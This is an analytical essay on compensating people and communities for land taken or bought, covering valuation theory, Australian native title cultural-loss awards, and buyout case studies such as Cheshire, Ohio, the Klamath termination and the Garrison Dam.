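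A family that earns $200,000 a year and values its land as much as two doublings of its income would pay up to $150,000 to keep it. An equally attached family that earns $20,000 would pay up to $15,000. An agency that measured value by what people would pay would therefore conclude that the rich family's land mattered ten times as much. Asking what people would accept does not remove the bias, since the rich family would also want ten times as much to leave. A poor community may sell for a low price because it needs the money, even if it cares about its land as much as anyone.

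In some cases, no payment may be enough. Suppose money can raise a family's well-being to 10 points at most. If the family has 6 points from its income and 5 from its land, no payment for the land can bring it back to 11. Michael Hanemann showed in *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (1991) that the gap between the two measures can range from zero to infinity, depending largely on how well other goods can substitute for the one in question. Another farm is a decent substitute for many farmers, but another lake would not have been one for the people of Taos Pueblo.

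### Rings, friends and homelands

In *Property and Personhood* (1982), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin gives a different account of why replacement can fail. She compares a wedding ring stolen from a jeweler with one stolen from a loving wearer. Insurance money fully compensates the jeweler, but the wearer could buy an identical ring and still have lost something. Radin calls the jeweler's ring fungible property and the wearer's ring personal property. She thinks the law should protect property more strongly the more closely it is bound up with its owner's personhood.

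Radin relies partly on social consensus to distinguish healthy attachments to things from unhealthy ones, such as a miser's attachment to gold. This is risky for a protected community because the consensus usually reflects the views of its more numerous neighbors. The justices who decided *Tee-Hit-Ton*, for example, thought a fenced farm deserved payment but a clan's salmon coast did not.

*Residential Protectionism and the Legal Mythology of Home* (Stern 2009) argues that people generally cope well with moving house and that their social ties matter more to them than the building. This is a good objection to special treatment for homeowners, but a weaker argument for buying out a whole village, since the sale may break those social ties too.

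The philosopher Joseph Raz argues in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some pairs of goods are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal. Suppose a villager thinks that neither the valley nor $1 million is better. If the two were equal, $1,010,000 would be better than the valley. If the villager doesn't think the larger sum is better, the valley and $1 million are not equal.

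Raz thinks that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. Someone who would end a friendship for $50,000 is not much of a friend. But refusing the money doesn't mean valuing the friendship at more than $50,000, because part of being a friend is not treating the friendship as something for sale. On this view, a people that refuses to name a price for its land may be accurately describing its relationship to the land rather than bargaining.

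An economist would reply that people trade such goods all the time. They take jobs far from their friends, and young people leave ancestral villages for better wages. Raz could answer that moving away for a job is different from selling a friend, even if you end up seeing the friend just as rarely. I might leave my village for a salary and still be outraged if someone offered me the same money to have it flooded. This answer seems right to me, but accepting it means granting that people do weigh these goods against money, at least indirectly.

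Refusing to price land can also lead others to pay nothing for it. A planner adding up the costs of a dam has to enter some figure for a burial ground, and a blank counts as zero. Calling a place priceless protects it only if the owner can veto the taking. Once the state can take the land at an official price, the taker pays nothing for whatever the court leaves out of that price.

### Adding money to a peace deal

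If some people refuse to trade sacred things, a larger offer might make them angrier. Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007) tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, with experiments on Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. All participants opposed the compromises on offer, but some were also "moral absolutists", who rejected any trade over the issue however much their people would gain. Absolutists made up 46 percent of the 601 settlers, 54 percent of the 719 students and roughly 80 percent of the 535 refugees.

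The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. Settlers, for example, read about one of these:

- Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank, and there would be two states.
- Israel would do the same, and the United States would pay it $1 billion a year for 100 years.
- Israel would do the same, and the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them.

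The added benefit reduced anger and support for violent opposition among people who were not absolutists, as an economist would expect, but increased both among absolutists. Among absolutists, a symbolic concession from the other side cut the odds of intense support for violence by three-quarters for settlers, and the odds of intense anger by about half for students. Yet it did not make people more confident that the deal would work.

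The deals were hypothetical, so people could express anger in the survey without giving anything up. The money was also modest. $1 billion a year was only about $140 for each Israeli, so the offer may have seemed insulting. But in some versions the added benefit was a life free of war and terrorism, which is substantial, and absolutists still reacted badly. The experiments do not show how people would respond to a much larger payment, such as a million dollars for each family.

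Later evidence comes largely from the same researchers. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *Sacred Conflicts* (2012), Atran reports similar effects among Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians, including over Iran's right to nuclear capability, which was not a religious issue at first. *What Sustains Wars* (2025) repeats the warning that material incentives could backfire, but it is not an independent replication because it comes from the same research program.

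An older Swiss study, *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, 1997), found something similar in peacetime. About 51 percent of residents surveyed in a village said they would accept a nuclear waste site there, but only about 25 percent did when the question included compensation. Payment probably weakened their sense of civic duty, so the study supports the general pattern better than it supports the theory of sacred values.

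The split between absolutists and everyone else may matter most for a community facing an offer, because the same money can win over some members and strengthen others' opposition.

### How Australian judges priced a spiritual loss

American courts leave attachment to land out of the price, but Australian courts have tried to value it in money. Native title is the Australian term for land rights that Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander peoples hold under their own laws and customs. When a government extinguishes or impairs those rights, judges assess the economic loss and the cultural loss separately.

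The leading case, *Northern Territory v Griffiths* (2019), concerned land in the town of Timber Creek. The Ngaliwurru and Nungali peoples had rights to use the land but not to keep others out. The Northern Territory had impaired or extinguished these rights through 53 acts, including land grants and public works. To value the economic loss, the courts started from freehold value, the market price of full ownership. The trial judge awarded 80 percent of it, an appeal court 65 percent and the High Court 50 percent, according to the High Court of Australia's *Northern Territory of Australia v Mr A. Griffiths (Deceased) and Lorraine Jones* (2019). The High Court's award for economic loss was A$320,250, plus A$910,100 in simple interest.

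Justice Gageler reached the same 50 percent by imagining a negotiation. The holders could make almost no commercial use of their rights, so on economic grounds alone they would give them up for almost nothing. A buyer would pay up to the full freehold value to clear the title, and two fair-minded parties would settle on the midpoint. The model works only because he assumed that the holders would receive separate compensation for their cultural loss.

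Kiefel, Bell and their colleagues on the High Court of Australia approved an award of A$1.3 million for cultural loss. The trial judge had first asked what connection the claimants had with the land under their own laws, then how the government's acts had affected that connection, and finally what sum would be appropriate. The Northern Land Council's *Compensation awarded in Timber Creek in Australian first* reports that the Northern Territory wanted to tie the sum to the land's price, arguing that cultural loss was worth only 10 percent of the land's economic value.

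The governments also wanted the court to look at each plot separately. The High Court instead compared the claimants' beliefs about their country to one large painting in which the government had punched holes, and judged the damage by its effect on the whole painting rather than by the size of the holes. Water tanks on the Dingo Dreaming, an ancestral being's route across the land, could therefore do harm far beyond the ground they stood on.

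The figure of A$1.3 million cannot be calculated from any of this. The judges called it a "social judgment" about what Australians would consider appropriate, fair or just, and asked only whether it was wildly too high or too low. They would presumably have approved A$1 million or A$2 million as well.

The claimants had also signed commercial contracts that provided for payments if a company damaged a sacred site. The court did not accept these contracts as evidence that the claimants had put a price on the sites, because the payments were only estimates made in advance and the contracts had other terms, such as a duty to repair the damage. A community can agree on remedies for accidental damage without being willing to sell the site.

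The award went to the group as a whole, including members not yet born, and the group decides how to share it.

### Larger awards in 2026

Two judges have since made much larger awards. In *Davey on behalf of the Gudanji, Yanyuwa and Yanyuwa-Marra Peoples*, Banks-Smith (2026) assessed the cultural loss at A$60 million for the McArthur River zinc, lead and silver mine, which had diverted part of the river. She then deducted 10 percent for benefits the mine's owner had promised in a separate agreement.

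In May 2026, Justice Stephen Burley of the Federal Court of Australia awarded A$150 million for cultural loss in *Yindjibarndi Ngurra Aboriginal Corporation RNTBC v State of Western Australia (No 2)*. The mining company Fortescue had built iron ore mines on Yindjibarndi country without the people's agreement and destroyed 124 heritage sites, all with the state's approval.

| Case | Economic loss, before interest | Cultural loss | Cultural loss as a multiple of economic loss |
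|---|---|---|---|
| Timber Creek (2019) | A$320,250 | A$1.3 million | 4 |
| McArthur River (2026) | A$743,408 | A$54 million | 73 |
| Yindjibarndi (2026) | about A$100,000 | A$150 million | about 1,500 |

The Yindjibarndi case shows how little of a community's loss market value can measure. The mining titles covered 563 square kilometers, mostly suited to grazing, so an award based only on freehold value would have been less than A$180 per square kilometer.

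The Yindjibarndi case also shows how uncertain the value of cultural loss is. The Yindjibarndi asked for A$1 billion for it, and Fortescue proposed no more than A$8 million. Scaling up the Timber Creek award by area would have given about A$576 million, which Justice Burley rejected as excessive. Courts have set native title compensation only three times (Zillmann, Doyle and colleagues, 2026, *Federal Court delivers record cultural loss award*), so judges have little to compare a new claim with.

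The compensation did not account for the value to the taker. The Yindjibarndi argued that mining companies in the region typically pay traditional owners a royalty of about 0.5 percent, which would have come to more than A$800 million over the life of the mines. Burley held that the law did not allow this measure and that the Yindjibarndi had not proved the figure in any case. If the Yindjibarndi are right about the usual royalty, Fortescue will pay less than a fifth of what an agreement would have cost. A company that expected such a result would have little reason to negotiate.

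Burley also refused to compensate the Yindjibarndi for a split in their community over whether to make a deal with Fortescue, because he found no legal basis for counting the split as cultural loss from the mining titles. The award was a record for cultural loss, but it did not cover one of the more direct threats to the group's continuity.

The compensation amount could still change. Xinhua's *West Australian gov't to appeal Aboriginal compensation ruling against mining giant Fortescue* (2026) reports that the Yindjibarndi voted unanimously in July to appeal for more. Western Australia and Fortescue have also appealed, according to McNamara's *Fortescue third to appeal against Federal Court’s native title compensation ruling* (2026).

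### Fixed premiums

Some states avoid these judgments by adding a fixed percentage to market value. Since 2006, Michigan's constitution has required at least 125 percent of market value when the state takes somebody's main home. An Indiana law passed the same year requires 125 percent for farmland and 150 percent for an owner-occupied home in certain takings that transfer the property to a private party.

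India's land acquisition act of 2013 is more generous. It multiplies the market value of rural land by a factor of one to two, then doubles the result with a payment called a solatium, meant to compensate owners for being forced to sell. Rural owners can therefore get two to four times market value. Part of the increase probably corrects for understated market values, because Indian buyers and sellers have often reported low prices to save tax.

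Michigan's rate, if it applied to the whole farm, would bring compensation for the $400,000 homestead to $500,000, and India's would bring it to between $800,000 and $1.6 million. Payment at the top Indian rate would exceed the family's minimum of $1.2 million. But an absentee owner of similar land who would have sold for $400,000 would receive the same amount, and a family that wanted $6 million would receive far less than its minimum. A fixed premium costs little to administer because nobody has to measure attachment, but without that measurement it can't reflect how attached each owner is.

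Paying a multiple of market value works worst where land is cheap but means a great deal to its people. In the Yindjibarndi case, four times the economic loss would be about A$400,000, less than 0.3 percent of what Justice Burley awarded for cultural loss.

India's act also requires 80 percent of affected families to consent before the state acquires land for a private company. This protects the power to refuse more than the solatium does, although a family that refuses can still lose its land if enough others consent.

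### What a higher price repairs

The family that would sell its farm for no less than $1.2 million would, by its own account, be as well off with that money as with the farm. A higher price can therefore make up for nearly everything the family loses except the power to refuse. Legislatures could probably fix much of the injustice in ordinary takings by paying more.

A homeland with no adequate substitute is different. Middleton Cheedy, a Yindjibarndi witness, told the court that the mine "is like a death for me." Courts award damages for deaths too, although the money doesn't make the family whole. Paying nothing would be worse for the survivors and for anyone who might be killed next. An award of A$150 million similarly corrects a valuation that treated the loss as almost nothing. Spread over the 124 destroyed sites alone, it comes to about A$1.2 million each, which might persuade the next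 company to move a road or a waste dump.

Money can repair some cultural loss if it pays for the right things. The McArthur River agreement included funds for a place to keep important artefacts and for a group of Gudanji rangers. Banks-Smith accepted that some of the agreement's benefits reduced the loss, but only by a tenth.

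## How voluntary buyouts can dissolve a community

A buyer can sometimes get every household in a village to accept a price that leaves them all worse off. This is possible because the lowest price a household will accept depends partly on whether it expects its neighbors to stay. The outcome can still seem as fair as possible, because nobody lost a home without accepting the price.

### A village that sells at a loss

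Suppose each of a village's 90 households values staying at $140,000, plus $60,000 multiplied by the share of its neighbors who remain. The first amount covers the house, the garden and the view, and the second covers whatever depends on other people, such as a school, a shop and somebody to look in on an old man who lives alone. While everyone stays, staying is worth $200,000 to each household.

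A company offers 180 to any household that wants to sell. At first nobody should accept, but the offer looks better as people leave:

| Neighbors who have left | Value of staying | Better choice at an offer of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | Stay |
| One-sixth | 190 | Stay |
| One-third | 180 | Either |
| Half | 170 | Sell |
| All | 140 | Sell |

Once more than a third of the neighbors have gone, everyone who remains is better off selling, and each sale makes staying less attractive for the rest. If all 90 sell, each ends up with 180 instead of 200, even though each may have made the best choice available at the time. The economist Thomas Schelling used similar reasoning in 1971 to explain how a neighborhood can become segregated even if few residents want that.

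A household that expects a third of its neighbors to sell has the same reason to sell as one that has already seen a third leave, so selling can start before anyone has left. The same offer can therefore leave the village whole or empty, depending on what households expect each other to do.

The company can pay even less by making offers to the households one at a time. If each household considers only how many neighbors remain, the first will want a little over $200,000 and the last a little over $140,000. The average is about $170,000, so the company gets the village for roughly $15.3 million, although living there was worth $18 million to the residents.

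Real households differ. Suppose 30 of the 90 have weaker ties, and staying is worth only $170,000 to them even if everyone else stays. They sell for $180,000 and gain $10,000 each. The other 60 have now lost just over a third of their neighbors, so they sell too and lose $20,000 each. The gains total $300,000 and the losses total $1.2 million.

In the tipping village, the last household to sell is in the weakest position because its neighbors are gone, whereas in Guidacres each owner could gain by selling last. Holdouts are a bigger danger when a buyer needs every parcel, as for a reservoir, and tipping is more likely when the buyer needs only some.

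### Adding a threat of condemnation

Now suppose that, with probability p, the state will condemn a house and pay its market value of 100. If everyone else stays, refusing to sell is then worth 200 − 100p on average. An offer of 150 is worth more than that if p is above one half, so every household would accept it even if all its neighbors stayed. For an offer of 180, p only has to be above one fifth.

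Even a smaller threat of condemnation reduces the number of neighbors who must leave before an offer becomes attractive. Without any threat, an offer of 150 becomes attractive only after about 83 percent of the neighbors have left. With a one-in-four chance of condemnation, the same offer becomes attractive after about 56 percent have left. The state may never condemn a house, and all 90 sales will look voluntary.

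### Cheshire, Ohio

Cheshire was a village of 221 people on the Ohio River, next to a huge coal plant owned by the utility American Electric Power (AEP). In 2001 the plant started running new equipment to reduce one pollutant, but it slightly increased another, which sometimes hung over the village as a bluish haze. According to the Los Angeles Times' *To Holdouts, Offer to Buy Ohio Town Is Dust in Wind*, residents complained of burning eyes and blistered lips, and a few hired a lawyer. Then someone suggested, perhaps half in jest, that the company buy the town.

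The residents' lawyers took the idea to AEP, which wanted the riverfront for unloading coal. The two sides reached a preliminary agreement in April 2002. AEP would pay $20 million, and homeowners would get roughly two to three times the assessed value of their property in return for promising not to sue over any illness. By August, perhaps half a dozen owners were refusing. On September 24, American Electric Power (2002) announced that it had accepted agreements from most residents.

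Economists would normally expect more holdouts, since the plant was worth far more than the town. For *Selling Mayberry*, Parchomovsky and Siegelman (2004) did ethnographic research in Cheshire to find out why there were so few. They argue that the standard theory treats owners as isolated bargainers and leaves out the community, in which each household's decision depends on what the others do.

The terms of the deal also gave owners little reason to hold out. AEP did not negotiate with individuals, and the residents and their lawyers decided how to divide the money, so an owner who held out could not get a better price from the company. AEP could also withdraw if the parcels it needed most were missing, so an owner who refused to sell one of those parcels could prevent the neighbors from being paid. But AEP did not need every house. Bill Sigmon, an AEP executive, said afterwards that the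 refusals "didn't affect the importance of the deal to us."

Scott Lucas, a former mayor, came close to describing the tipping model. "We would have been happy to stay here," he told the Los Angeles Times, but he thought anyone who didn't sell would probably end up with a house that "won't be worth a dime."

The model assumes that people would rather have kept the village whole, which does not fit everything that happened in Cheshire. The residents' own lawyers proposed the sale, and many residents were thrilled with the price. The smokestacks and coal piles had already depressed property values, and some households may have preferred the money even if all their neighbors had stayed.

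Why staying had become less attractive also matters. WOSU's *Documentary Examines Life In Cheshire After AEP Buyout* (2016) reports that most residents left because of pollution. But the reporter who visited in August 2002, after a $7 million repair had apparently dealt with the haze, found few people worried about their health. If pollution was the main reason, AEP had lowered the value of living in Cheshire before it made an offer. The model takes that value as given, but a powerful neighbor can often change it.

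The offer also damaged the community before anyone had moved. Rhea Hopkins, who lived outside the village and co-owned a hair salon, said that the dispute was "tearing lifelong friendships apart," according to the Herald-Standard's *Power company offers cash for homes*. AEP bought homes only inside the village limits, and people living just outside complained that they would lose their neighbors and get nothing.

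Some residents did not care how many others stayed. Gladys Rife, who was 80, vowed to remain even if she had to preach the Sunday sermon herself. A few people like her can slow a village's collapse, but they can't keep a school or a shop open.

AEP said in 2002 that Cheshire would keep its status as a legal entity and that the deal preserved the community. *When the lights go out in Cheshire* (Buckley, 2010) describes the village's purchase and "subsequent demolition." When Martin (2014) went there for The Atlantic, Lucas was living in one of the few houses still standing. A village can evidently keep its legal status through a buyout while losing most of its residents.

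### Mason County, Kentucky

In the spring of 2025, a company that would not give its name approached dozens of landowners in Mason County about a site for a data center. It offered Ida Huddleston, now 82, about $60,000 an acre for 71 acres, and her daughter, Delsia Bare, $48,000 an acre for 463 acres. Farmland in the county sells for roughly $6,000 an acre. The two offers together came to more than $26 million, according to Gioino (2026), in *Meet the 82-year-old Kentucky grandma who turned down $26 million*. (Farm Policy News' *Farmers Increasingly Rejecting Data Center Bids for Land* (2026) quotes a figure of more than $33 million for 650 acres.)

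Bare briefly signed a contract to sell, then pulled out. She said she had signed partly because she worried about what would happen if the company invoked eminent domain. That prospect could frighten an owner who did not want to sell. If Bare valued her farm at $60,000 an acre and expected a court to award $6,000, a 23 percent chance of condemnation would have been enough to make selling at $48,000 the better choice. The company did not even need the power to condemn land, as long as she thought it might have it.

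Secrecy made it harder for the landowners to act together. Tim Grosser, a cattle farmer at the same site, would have had to sign a nondisclosure agreement to learn more about the project. He and his son also refused an offer of $35,000 an acre, according to LEX 18's *Mason County family offered almost $8M for farm*. In the tipping model, each household's decision depends on what it believes about the others. An owner who has signed such an agreement may be unable to tell the neighbors what is planned, so those who haven't signed have to guess.

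The project went ahead without these families. The company assembled land from owners who agreed to sell, and the local planning commission approved rezoning more than 2,000 acres. As of August 2026, the plan was to build the data center next to the farm of the Huddleston family, whose power to refuse covered only its own fields.

The sellers probably did well at several times the market price, so Mason County is closer to the village of mixed households, where the people who want to leave gain and the people who want to stay bear part of the harm, than to a case in which everyone loses. County officials say the project will bring hundreds of permanent jobs, which would benefit people who own no land, but Huddleston doesn't believe it will.

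### The Klamath ballot of 1958

The Klamath Tribe of southern Oregon, which included Modoc and Yahooskin people, held 590,000 acres of rich timberland in trust, according to Fixico's *Termination and Restoration in Oregon*. In 1954, Congress passed the Klamath Termination Act, which ended federal supervision of the tribe's property. Each member could withdraw from the tribe and take a share of its assets in cash, or remain and keep a share in land under a private trustee. Members could not choose to keep the reservation as it was, under federal protection.

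The vote appeared to show overwhelming consent, with 1,659 of 2,133 enrolled members, or about 78 percent, choosing to withdraw. The Bureau of Indian Affairs counted only 80 valid ballots to remain, and another 394 members remained by default. Levine's 1972 magazine article *The Termination of the Klamath Indians* describes one man who still carried his uncast ballot in an attaché case because he thought that choosing between cash and a new trust was no choice at all.

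It is hard to say whether some members of the tribe took the money because they thought others would. Members chose in a single election, so they did not watch their neighbors leave first. They could have guessed that most people would take the money, but nobody seems to have asked them whether they did. One member recalled that many did not understand termination and were afraid of any new trust.

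The act had also made membership less valuable for everyone. Members would lose the federal services they received as Indians whether or not they withdrew. The tribal roll closed on August 13, 1954, the day the act became law, and no child born later could join. Elnathan Davis, who led a committee to save the remaining land, had five children born before that date and five born after it, so only the older five legally belonged to the tribe.

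The withdrawing members received more than $75 million, or about $45,300 each, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Proclamation Completes Klamath Indian Termination Act* (1961). The cash came from selling most of the reservation, much of which became a national forest. Some former members sued, arguing the price was too low, and settled in 1972 for another $23 million.

The members who remained kept 135,000 acres, which a bank managed for them in a trust. Every five years they voted on whether to continue it. They did so in 1964, but in 1969 a majority voted to leave the bank. The bank's administrators announced that they had no alternative but to liquidate everything. Critics of the sale said the members had voted to express no confidence in the bank, not to give up the land. Davis's committee wanted a referendum on setting up a new trust, but the bank refused to hold one. In 1973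 Congress ordered the Secretary of Agriculture to condemn the forest that the bank had to sell, and authorized up to $70 million for it.

In 1986 Congress restored federal recognition of the tribe, along with its treaty rights and its members' access to federal services. But under the U.S. Code's *Title 25* (2009), the act did not alter any property right. The tribe was left with about 300 acres in a dozen small pieces, about 0.05 percent of its former timberland. However, a federal appeals court had already held in *Kimball v. Callahan* (1974) that even members who had taken the cash could still hunt and fish on the former reservation under the treaty of 1864.

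The individual payments did not make up for the loss of a common livelihood. The Oregon History Project cites a 1976 survey that found that few Klamath owned land or were otherwise economically independent. Termination ended federal services at the same time, so the survey cannot show how much of this resulted from the way the money was paid.

### Voting as a village

The households in the tipping village need a way to decide together whether to sell before any of them decides alone. If all 90 vote on whether the company may buy the entire village at 180, each compares 180 with 200 and votes no. This works only if the company can't also buy houses separately. Otherwise it can lose the vote and then approach households one by one.

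Shareholders face the same problem in a corporate takeover. Someone who thinks the bid is too low may sell anyway, for fear of becoming a minority owner in a company the bidder controls. In *Toward Undistorted Choice and Equal Treatment in Corporate Takeovers* (1985), the legal scholar Lucian Bebchuk proposed asking shareholders separately whether they want the takeover to happen and whether they want to sell their shares if it does. A village could do the same with sale contracts that take effect only if most households say they want the buyout.

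Michael Heller and Rick Hills apply a collective vote to real neighborhoods in *Land Assembly Districts* (2008). The owners in a district would decide by majority vote whether to sell the whole area to a developer and would share the price. An owner who opted out could receive market value instead, but would still lose the land if the majority voted to sell. Heller and Hills mainly wanted to solve the holdout problem without ordinary condemnation, but their plan also protects a neighborhood from tipping if the developer has to go through the district.

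In a related proposal, *Tender Offer Taking* (Bernstein, 2022) would require governments to follow a process before using eminent domain. The process is designed to neutralize opportunistic holdouts and to leave a community alone unless the project is worth more than the disruption.

A simple majority can still approve a sale that does more harm than good. Suppose 50 of the 90 households have the weaker ties. They vote for the offer of $180,000 per household and gain $10,000 each, while the other 40 lose $20,000 each, so the village loses $300,000 overall. A two-thirds rule would require 60 votes and block the sale. It would also block an offer of $195,000, which would bring the village a net gain of more than $1 million. The company could, however, win everyone over by offering slightly more than $200,000.

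India's 2013 land acquisition act lowers its consent threshold from 80 to 70 percent when the state acquires land for public-private partnerships, and it requires no such consent for the state's own projects. The act mainly counts the consent of families whose land or buildings the state is taking, so farm laborers and tenants can lose their livelihoods without a vote. States can also weaken the rule, as Gujarat did in 2016 by exempting several kinds of projects.

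Consent by assembly has sometimes worked well in India under a different law. In *Orissa Mining Corporation v. Ministry of Environment and Forests* (2013), the Supreme Court referred a proposal for a bauxite mine in the Niyamgiri hills, home to the Dongria Kondh people, to the village assemblies there. All 12 assemblies rejected it, and the national government then refused permission. The villagers voted in public on one question, and the mining company could not bypass the vote by buying out one family at a time.

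No voting rule protects a village from a credible threat of condemnation. If households think their homes have more than a one-in-five chance of being condemned for 100, they will rightly vote to accept the offer of 180. The wording of the question matters as much as the threshold. The 78 percent Klamath vote would have satisfied even the three-fourths rule in the Fort Laramie Treaty, but the ballot did not include the question of whether the tribe wanted to keep its reservation.

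### Land that members cannot sell

Collective title protects a community more than a vote does, because no member has a parcel to sell. The Saramaka clans hold their land this way, so a company that wants it has to deal with a body that can refuse. New Zealand has a less absolute rule for Māori freehold land, which usually has many owners. Under a 1993 act, owners holding at least 75 percent of the shares must normally consent to a sale, and relatives and others connected to the land have the first right to buy.

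These rules are secure only as long as the government upholds them. The Klamath held their forest in common until Congress let each member take a share in cash. A restriction on sale also doesn't prevent a taking, as happened to the Tuscaroras.

Farmers who own their land separately can get some of the same protection by selling their development rights to a land trust. The trust, usually a nonprofit, pays the owner to accept a permanent ban on building. The owner keeps the farm and can sell it, but only as farmland. The payment also helps families who would otherwise have sold because they needed cash.

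Development rights are hard for a local trust to afford once a developer has arrived. At $48,000 an acre for a data center site and $6,000 for farmland, the rights to Bare's 463 acres would be worth about $19 million. At the same prices, the rights to the 2,000 acres in the rezoning would be worth about $84 million, which hardly any local trust could raise. The rights might have cost very little before anybody wanted to build there. Even a successful purchase might not keep neighbors in place, since a farmer can still sell the preserved fields to someone who visits twice a year.

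### Members who want to leave

All these rules, like a community's veto, bind members who would rather take the money. A young woman in a village with collective title may want to study in a city but own nothing of value apart from her interest in the land. If the village is poor, the outsider's offer may be her best chance to go.

The rules restrict selling land to outsiders, though, not moving away. A community can let her go, give her money to start out and keep a place for her if she returns. It could pay her what her share is worth as village land, since the extra money in the outsider's offer is partly payment for something that belongs to everyone. In the village of 90 households, each departure reduces the value held by the neighbors by up to 60 in total, and the seller doesn't compensate them for the loss.

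Exit payments have to be within the community's means. The Klamath act gave members the right to leave with a full share in cash, and because most of the tribe's wealth was forest, paying them meant selling forest. A safer rule would pay departing members in installments out of timber income and limit the total paid each year. If 78 percent of members still wanted to leave, they would have to wait a long time, but it would be hard to argue that the minority should decide for them.

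Such a rule can also cost one person a great deal of money. If Bare had wanted to sell and her county had allowed only sales at farmland prices, she would have received about $2.8 million instead of $22 million. Few people would give up that much for their neighbors, and a state that imposed the restriction without her consent would be doing something close to a taking. The restriction is much easier to defend if the members adopted it before anyone knew who would be tempted to sell, and if they can change it later.

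Regular votes on renewal would give later generations the same choice, as long as a vote against renewal does not trigger a sale. Members of the Klamath trust voted every five years on whether to keep the bank as trustee, and when they rejected it, their vote led to the sale of the forest.

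## What happened to communities that were paid

Between 1946 and 1966, the United States built five dams on the Missouri River whose reservoirs permanently flooded more than 350,000 acres on seven Indian reservations. Congress paid the tribes on all seven reservations and paid them all again decades later. Their history is some of the best evidence on how much money can help a community that has lost its land.

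### The Garrison Dam at Fort Berthold

The Garrison Dam in North Dakota flooded the most land. The Mandan, Hidatsa and Arikara, together called the Three Affiliated Tribes, share the Fort Berthold Reservation, and most of them lived in the wooded bottomlands along the river. Nazzaro (2007), in *Damages and Compensation for Tribes at Seven Reservations Affected by Dams*, told a Senate committee that the tribes lost 152,360 acres, including all their irrigable land. The Interior Department once estimated that 289 families, or 78 percent of those on the reservation, lived in the area to be flooded. Cultural Survival's *For the Taking* reports that 300 of 356 families (84 percent) moved, and also that more than 90 percent of the population did.

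Congress first told the Army to find the tribes comparable land. The Interior Secretary rejected the land the Army offered, and Congress switched to money. Construction began in spring 1946, more than three years before the tribes knew what they would get. They valued their loss at $21,981,000, and in 1949 Congress set the payment at $12,605,625. According to *Compensation Claims Analyses Overstate Economic Losses* (GAO, 1991), a review by Congress's audit office, the tribes seem to have accepted because they feared they would get less if they kept resisting. In 1950, when they could no longer vote on the dam itself, 525 of 991 adults voted to take the money.

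The payment was more generous than an ordinary condemnation award in that almost 60 percent of it was for losses that a market price mostly leaves out. Land, buildings and moving costs accounted for $5.1 million. The other $7.5 million was for "all other claims," which Congress understood to include spiritual ties and the loss of a homeland. The tribes still later sought more money.

In 1992 Congress acknowledged that it had not justly compensated the tribes, as GAO's *Additional Compensation for the Oahe Dam* notes, and authorized another $149.2 million. The tribes' consultant had estimated the income the flooded land would have produced. GAO thought those estimates were too high and that any such calculation would involve speculation. It suggested starting from the $9.4 million gap between what the tribes had asked for and what they got. Adjusting that gap for inflation up to 1990 gave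 $51.8 million. Applying interest at the corporate bond rate instead gave $149.2 million, the sum Congress chose. At 5 percent simple interest, which the Sioux received for the Black Hills, the gap would have grown to only about $28 million.

The second payment therefore corrected a low price from 1949 but was not based on any measure of what had happened to the tribes since. Some of what happened to them is on record, though the evidence is patchy.

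**Livelihood.** Before the dam, the tribal council said in a resolution that its people were "as nearly self-supporting as the average white community" (quoted in Capossela 2015, *Impacts of the Army Corps of Engineers' Pick-Sloan Program*). GAO found that reported Indian family incomes in the late 1940s were well below the national median. Both can be true, because families in the bottomlands got timber, game, fruit and water for free, and reported income did not include these. After the move they had to buy much more. Capossela writes that the livestock economy at Fort Berthold and three other reservations never fully recovered, and that the Army failed to replace roads, schools and water systems as the law required.

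**Settlement.** The families moved to dry plains above the valley, where deep wells often produced bad water. By 1967, more than 90 percent of the reservation's housing was substandard, and 81 percent of people had to carry water half a mile or more. Cultural Survival gives no comparable figures from before the dam, so it is unclear how much the dam added to this hardship. The reservoir also cut the reservation into pieces, which revived old divisions among its residents.

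**Self-government.** The tribes kept their council and most of their reservation. Congress gave back mineral rights under the lake in 1984, but the tribes, the Interior Department and North Dakota still dispute who owns the original riverbed. According to ELR's *Mandan, Hidatsa, and Arikara Nation v. U.S. Department of the Interior* (2026), a federal judge ruled in January 2026 that the question could not be decided without more facts. A taking can also remove a tribe's authority over land that stays inside its reservation. Downstream, the Supreme Court held in 1993 that the Cheyenne River Sioux had no power to regulate hunting by non-Indians on reservation land taken for the Oahe Dam.

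**Continuity.** Fewer families moved to cities for good than officials had expected, and a surprisingly large number of those who left came back. The water covered clan burial sites and Baby Hill, where women prayed for children, but the three peoples survived as a group with a shared government.

### What else was going on

The dam did not cause everything that went badly at Fort Berthold after 1950, and some of the people who left the reservation would have gone without it. Small farms were disappearing across the Great Plains, and federal policy was pushing Indians off reservations. *Impacts of the Relocation Program on Native American Migration and Fertility* estimates that a federal program for moving people to jobs in cities added almost 12,000 Native Americans to the average target city between 1960 and 1990, compared with other cities.

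Later gains are just as hard to attribute. Fort Berthold has had an oil boom since about 2008, and the Three Affiliated Tribes now have an income that has little to do with either payment.

The best test would compare Fort Berthold with a similar reservation that kept its valley, but the other reservations on this part of the river were flooded too. Some effects are clear without a comparison. A community whose irrigable land is all under a lake can no longer irrigate it, and no payment in 1949 could have bought more land in the same valley, because the Army was flooding that as well.

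### The Seneca and the Kinzua Dam

In the 1794 treaty that Justice Black cited in the Tuscarora case, the United States also promised never to disturb the Seneca in using their land in New York. In the 1960s the Army built the Kinzua Dam just over the border in Pennsylvania, and its reservoir took about 10,000 acres, or a third, of the Allegany Reservation. About 600 people had to move. (NZPA-Reuter's *Payment For Loss*, a news report from 1964, has most of the reservation being flooded. That is too high by area, but the valley floor was where many people lived.)

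Congress authorized $15 million for the Seneca Nation in 1964. The fund covered timber, gravel, wildlife and access to the river. About $12 million was for "rehabilitation," which meant generally improving the Seneca's economic and social conditions. The Nation built homes and community buildings and set up a scholarship fund, according to its newspaper, SNI News.

The Seneca received roughly $1,500 an acre, compared with $83 at Fort Berthold, which is more than ten times as much even after inflation. They also lost a smaller share of their reservation, and the families who moved went to two new settlements inside it. If payment can make up for a taking, it was more likely to do so for the Seneca than at Fort Berthold.

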